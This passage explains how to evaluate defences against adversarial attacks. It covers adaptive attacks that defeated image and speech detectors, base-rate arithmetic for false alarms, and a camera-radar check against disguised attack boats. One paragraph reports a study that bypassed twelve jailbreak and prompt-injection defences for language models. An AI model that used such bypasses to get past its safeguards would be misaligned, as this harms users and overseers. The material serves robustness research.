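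Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten published methods for detecting adversarial images. Six did significantly worse than their designers had claimed, even when the attacker was unaware of the detector and used a stronger standard attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector defeated all ten, although a few detectors forced larger changes to the image. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra class for attacked images caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average.

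Another of the ten resembled a consistency check. It ran the same network many times with random parts switched off, and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it failed because the detector still caught 60% of their attacks. They worked out why, gave the attack a different goal and succeeded 98% of the time. A designer who had stopped after the first attempt could have truthfully reported that the detector resisted an adaptive attack.

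Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test by that year, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They re-examined thirteen of the newer defences and got past all of them with techniques that were already well known.

One of the thirteen was the speech check from 2019, which compares the transcript of the start of a recording with the same part of the full transcript. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues noticed that these sometimes failed even with no limit on how much they could change the recording. An unlimited attack should always succeed eventually, so they suspected a fault in the attack. Their own version fooled both the recogniser and the check every time, even when the check cut the recording at a random point.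 Varying the cut made the attack only slightly harder, since the typical change to the sound was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the check.

The same pattern has since appeared in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

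### What a sound test reports

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call resisting attackers who ignore the defence "necessary but not sufficient". Adding more random inputs to the tests doesn't make them sufficient. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker may find one by searching for it.

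A useful report on a context defence covers at least the following:

- How the testers adapted the attack to the defence, and whether a longer or different search would have made it stronger.
- What the attacker could see and change. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A designer may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, such as a cryptographic key or a fresh random choice for each input. SCEME's learned parameters made a poor secret, because attacks designed on a substitute passed the real check just as often.
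- How often the defence flags scenes that are rare but harmless. An ordinary collection of photographs contains few rooftop tents or people under umbrellas, so a low average rate can hide a high one for exactly these scenes.
- What happens to the whole system after an alarm. In one picture from Li and colleagues, an attack changed the label of a horse, and SCEME raised a false alarm about a person in the same picture. They say this was rare, but a car that responded by ignoring the person would be more dangerous than one without the check.

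The threshold should also be chosen without using the test data. An operator has to choose it before the real data arrive, so a threshold chosen using the test data may give quite a different false positive rate in use than it did in the test. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) include this among ten common errors they looked for in 30 leading papers. They found at least three of the errors in every paper.

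### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate false positive rate can mislead when attacks are rare. Let π be the share of regions that an attacker has altered, r the share of those that the check catches (its recall) and f the false positive rate. The number of false alarms for each true one is

f(1 − π) / (rπ)

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, SCEME detected 54% of tampered stop signs. If an attacker has altered one region in a million, a billion regions include 1,000 altered ones. At the same rates, SCEME would detect 540 of these and miss 460. It would also flag 0.1% of the harmless regions, or about a million, which is about 1,850 false alarms for each altered region it detects.

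The next table keeps the same recall and false positive rate and changes only how common attacks are.

| Share of regions attacked | False alarms for each true one | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.18 | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,850 | 0.05% |

A test set with equal numbers of attacked and harmless regions corresponds to the top row, where almost every alarm is correct. The ROC-AUC is the same in every row. Arp and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial dataset that has a class ratio of 1 to 100. The detector's ROC curve looks excellent, but too few of its alarms are correct for many practical uses.

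Better recall would not help much. When one region in a million is altered, SCEME would still raise about 1,000 false alarms for each true one even if it caught every altered region. For half the alarms to be true at a recall of 54%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.85 million.

Security researchers call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson described it in 2000 for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false positive rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions at 0.1%.

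The burden on an operator also depends on whether the false-alarm rate is measured per region, per boat or per some other unit. A detector that examines 300 regions in each of ten pictures a second would produce three false alarms a second at a rate of 0.1% per region. A harbour check that wrongly flags 5% of boats would produce only five false alarms a day if 100 boats pass daily. The acceptable rate depends on the response to an alarm as well. Anthropic's two-stage system can send 10% of its traffic to a second classifier, but a car cannot brake hard for 10% of the objects it detects.

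### Does checking again help?

A camera can capture the same object again in the next frame, so the system could wait for two alarms in a row. Let f be the false positive rate for a single frame, and let q be the probability that a harmless object triggers the check again in the next frame after triggering it once. The false positive rate for the pair of frames is then f × q.

If the errors are independent, q equals f, and the false-alarm rate falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. If the detections are also independent, recall falls from 54% to 29%. With one object in a million under attack, there would be about 3.4 false alarms for each true one, instead of 1,850.

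But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a tent on a car roof is just as unusual a tenth of a second later. If half of the false alarms recur in the next frame, q is 0.5, and at the same recall there are still about 1,700 false alarms for each true one. If the system waited for a third or fourth alarm, the remaining alarms would mostly come from objects that look odd in every frame.

Missed attacks also tend to recur, because a patch that passes the check in one frame is still there in the next. An adaptive attacker can also prepare for several observations at once, as Tramèr and colleagues did for several cuts of the same recording. Repeating the check helps more when something relevant changes between observations, such as distance or viewing angle. A tester can measure how much repetition helps by running the check on long harmless recordings and counting how many separate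 objects set off repeated alarms.

### Evidence that the attacker cannot easily change

Combining several checks on one picture has a similar weakness, since a single change to the pixels can affect all of them. Three of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined combined several networks, in the hope that an attacker could not fool enough of them at once. The first had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack, but its designers had used attacks with very few steps. Larger steps and a longer search reduced its accuracy to 10%, and repeated runs with a second kind of attack reduced it to zero. The second defence's accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%, and the third's ended at 1.5%.

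Evidence from a sensor that the attacker can't reach, such as the car's own speed in PercepGuard, avoids this weakness. Physical limits can also help, because a printed pattern may easily change how a vehicle looks, but changing how it moves can slow the attack or defeat its purpose. A check on real movement therefore constrains the attacker, even if it cannot stop every attack.

### A camera, radar and a disguised boat

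Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, evaluated a defence of this kind for harbours and other coastal sites. Small uncrewed boats have struck warships and ports in the Black Sea and merchant ships in the Red Sea, where some attackers used fishing boats as camouflage. The type of an approaching boat can be estimated from the images of a camera on shore, but a disguise can make that estimate wrong. Radar measures how a boat moves but not what type it is. The defence checks whether the motion measured by radar is normal for the type of boat identified from the camera images.

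Unlike the basic version of PercepGuard, this defence does not rely on the camera to measure motion, so an attacker who fools the camera still has to make the boat's behaviour match its false label.

Reifschneider first used digital images to test whether printed patterns on the hull could fool the camera. The patterns hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, but in 420 attempts they never made the camera system label a hostile boat as harmless. A hidden boat still appears on radar, so a simple rule can raise an alarm when a radar track has no matching camera detection. A hostile boat labelled as harmless passes that rule because both sensors detect it. The rest of the study therefore assumes that the camera has already reported a harmless type. Reifschneider recommends reporting hidden boats and false labels separately because radar can expose only the hidden boats.

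The defence checks a boat's speed and its closing rate, which is how quickly the distance between the boat and the protected site shrinks. It compares each with a limit based on harmless traffic, with a separate limit for each type of boat where there were enough data. Harmless pleasure boats often go fast, so their speed limit has to be high, but they rarely head straight for the site at that speed.

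No public recordings of such attacks exist, so Reifschneider built test cases from a week of ordinary traffic off the United States. Each case starts with the recorded approach of a harmless boat and continues with a simulated run towards the site. The recordings came from transponders, which broadcast a vessel's position, and were used in place of radar data. Real radar is noisier and can lose a boat or confuse it with another.

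For boats labelled "recreational", the closing-rate check flagged 94% to 95% of direct approaches at 15 to 20 knots that began within 4 nautical miles. The speed check flagged 12%, but most of those alarms also occurred in the original harmless recordings, so they were not true detections. At about 30 knots, both checks flagged at least 96%. Reifschneider also tried more elaborate statistical models of normal movement, but the best flagged only 80% to 81% at 15 to 20 knots. Arp and colleagues recommend comparing complex methods with simple ones, partly because this can reveal such needless complexity.

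The camera's label contributed less than the design suggests. When Reifschneider gave every type of boat the same limit, the closing-rate check flagged only 3 to 5 percentage points fewer of these approaches. Most of the protection came from measuring movement towards a known site, whatever the boat looked like. The label mattered more for boats that appeared to be sailing boats. The check flagged all nine of these cases when sailing boats had their own limit and none when they shared the common limit, but the nine cases came from only five recorded trips.

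The defence raised an alarm if either check did. It flagged 37 of 757 harmless approaches, or 4.9%. Recreational boats accounted for 31 of the 37, and their false positive rate was 12.3%. A harbour with 100 approaches by recreational boats a day could expect about twelve false alarms a day from them. The overall rate understates the problem for these boats, which are the type a fast attacker would most plausibly imitate. Reifschneider had set the limits to flag about 5% of harmless approaches, but on new data the closing-rate check alone flagged 10.4% of recreational boats.

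The checks had even more trouble with the harmless recordings used to build the attacks. The closing-rate check flagged 27% of the test cases before the simulated attack began, and the speed check flagged 14%. Each recording had to show a boat coming close to the site, so these trips are a good example of rare but harmless behaviour.

Requiring both checks to agree before raising an alarm would remove only 5 of the speed check's 21 false alarms, because the closing-rate check also flagged the other 16. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be about one. Presumably, a harmless boat that travels fast near the site tends to set off both. Requiring agreement would also discard most of the detections at 15 to 20 knots, because only the closing-rate check made them.

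Some slow approaches escaped detection because they stayed within the limits for harmless boats. Reifschneider argues that moving slowly still puts an attacker at a disadvantage, since a slower boat takes longer to arrive and is more likely to attract attention in other ways. The argument is plausible, but the study did not test whether people would notice such a boat or respond in time. Even a correct alarm can come late. In simulated direct attacks from within 4 nautical miles, at speeds near the top of the normal range for each type of boat, the closing-rate check flagged 98% of boats but gave a median warning of only 2.3 minutes.

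The evaluation also assumes that the attacker cannot falsify the radar data and that the system matches each radar track to the right boat in the camera's view. In a crowded harbour, a wrong match could compare one boat's label with another boat's movement, which might cause a false alarm or hide a real mismatch. Reifschneider presents the results as a way to compare checks and choose which to test further. He calls for trials with synchronised cameras and radar before anyone relies on the checks.
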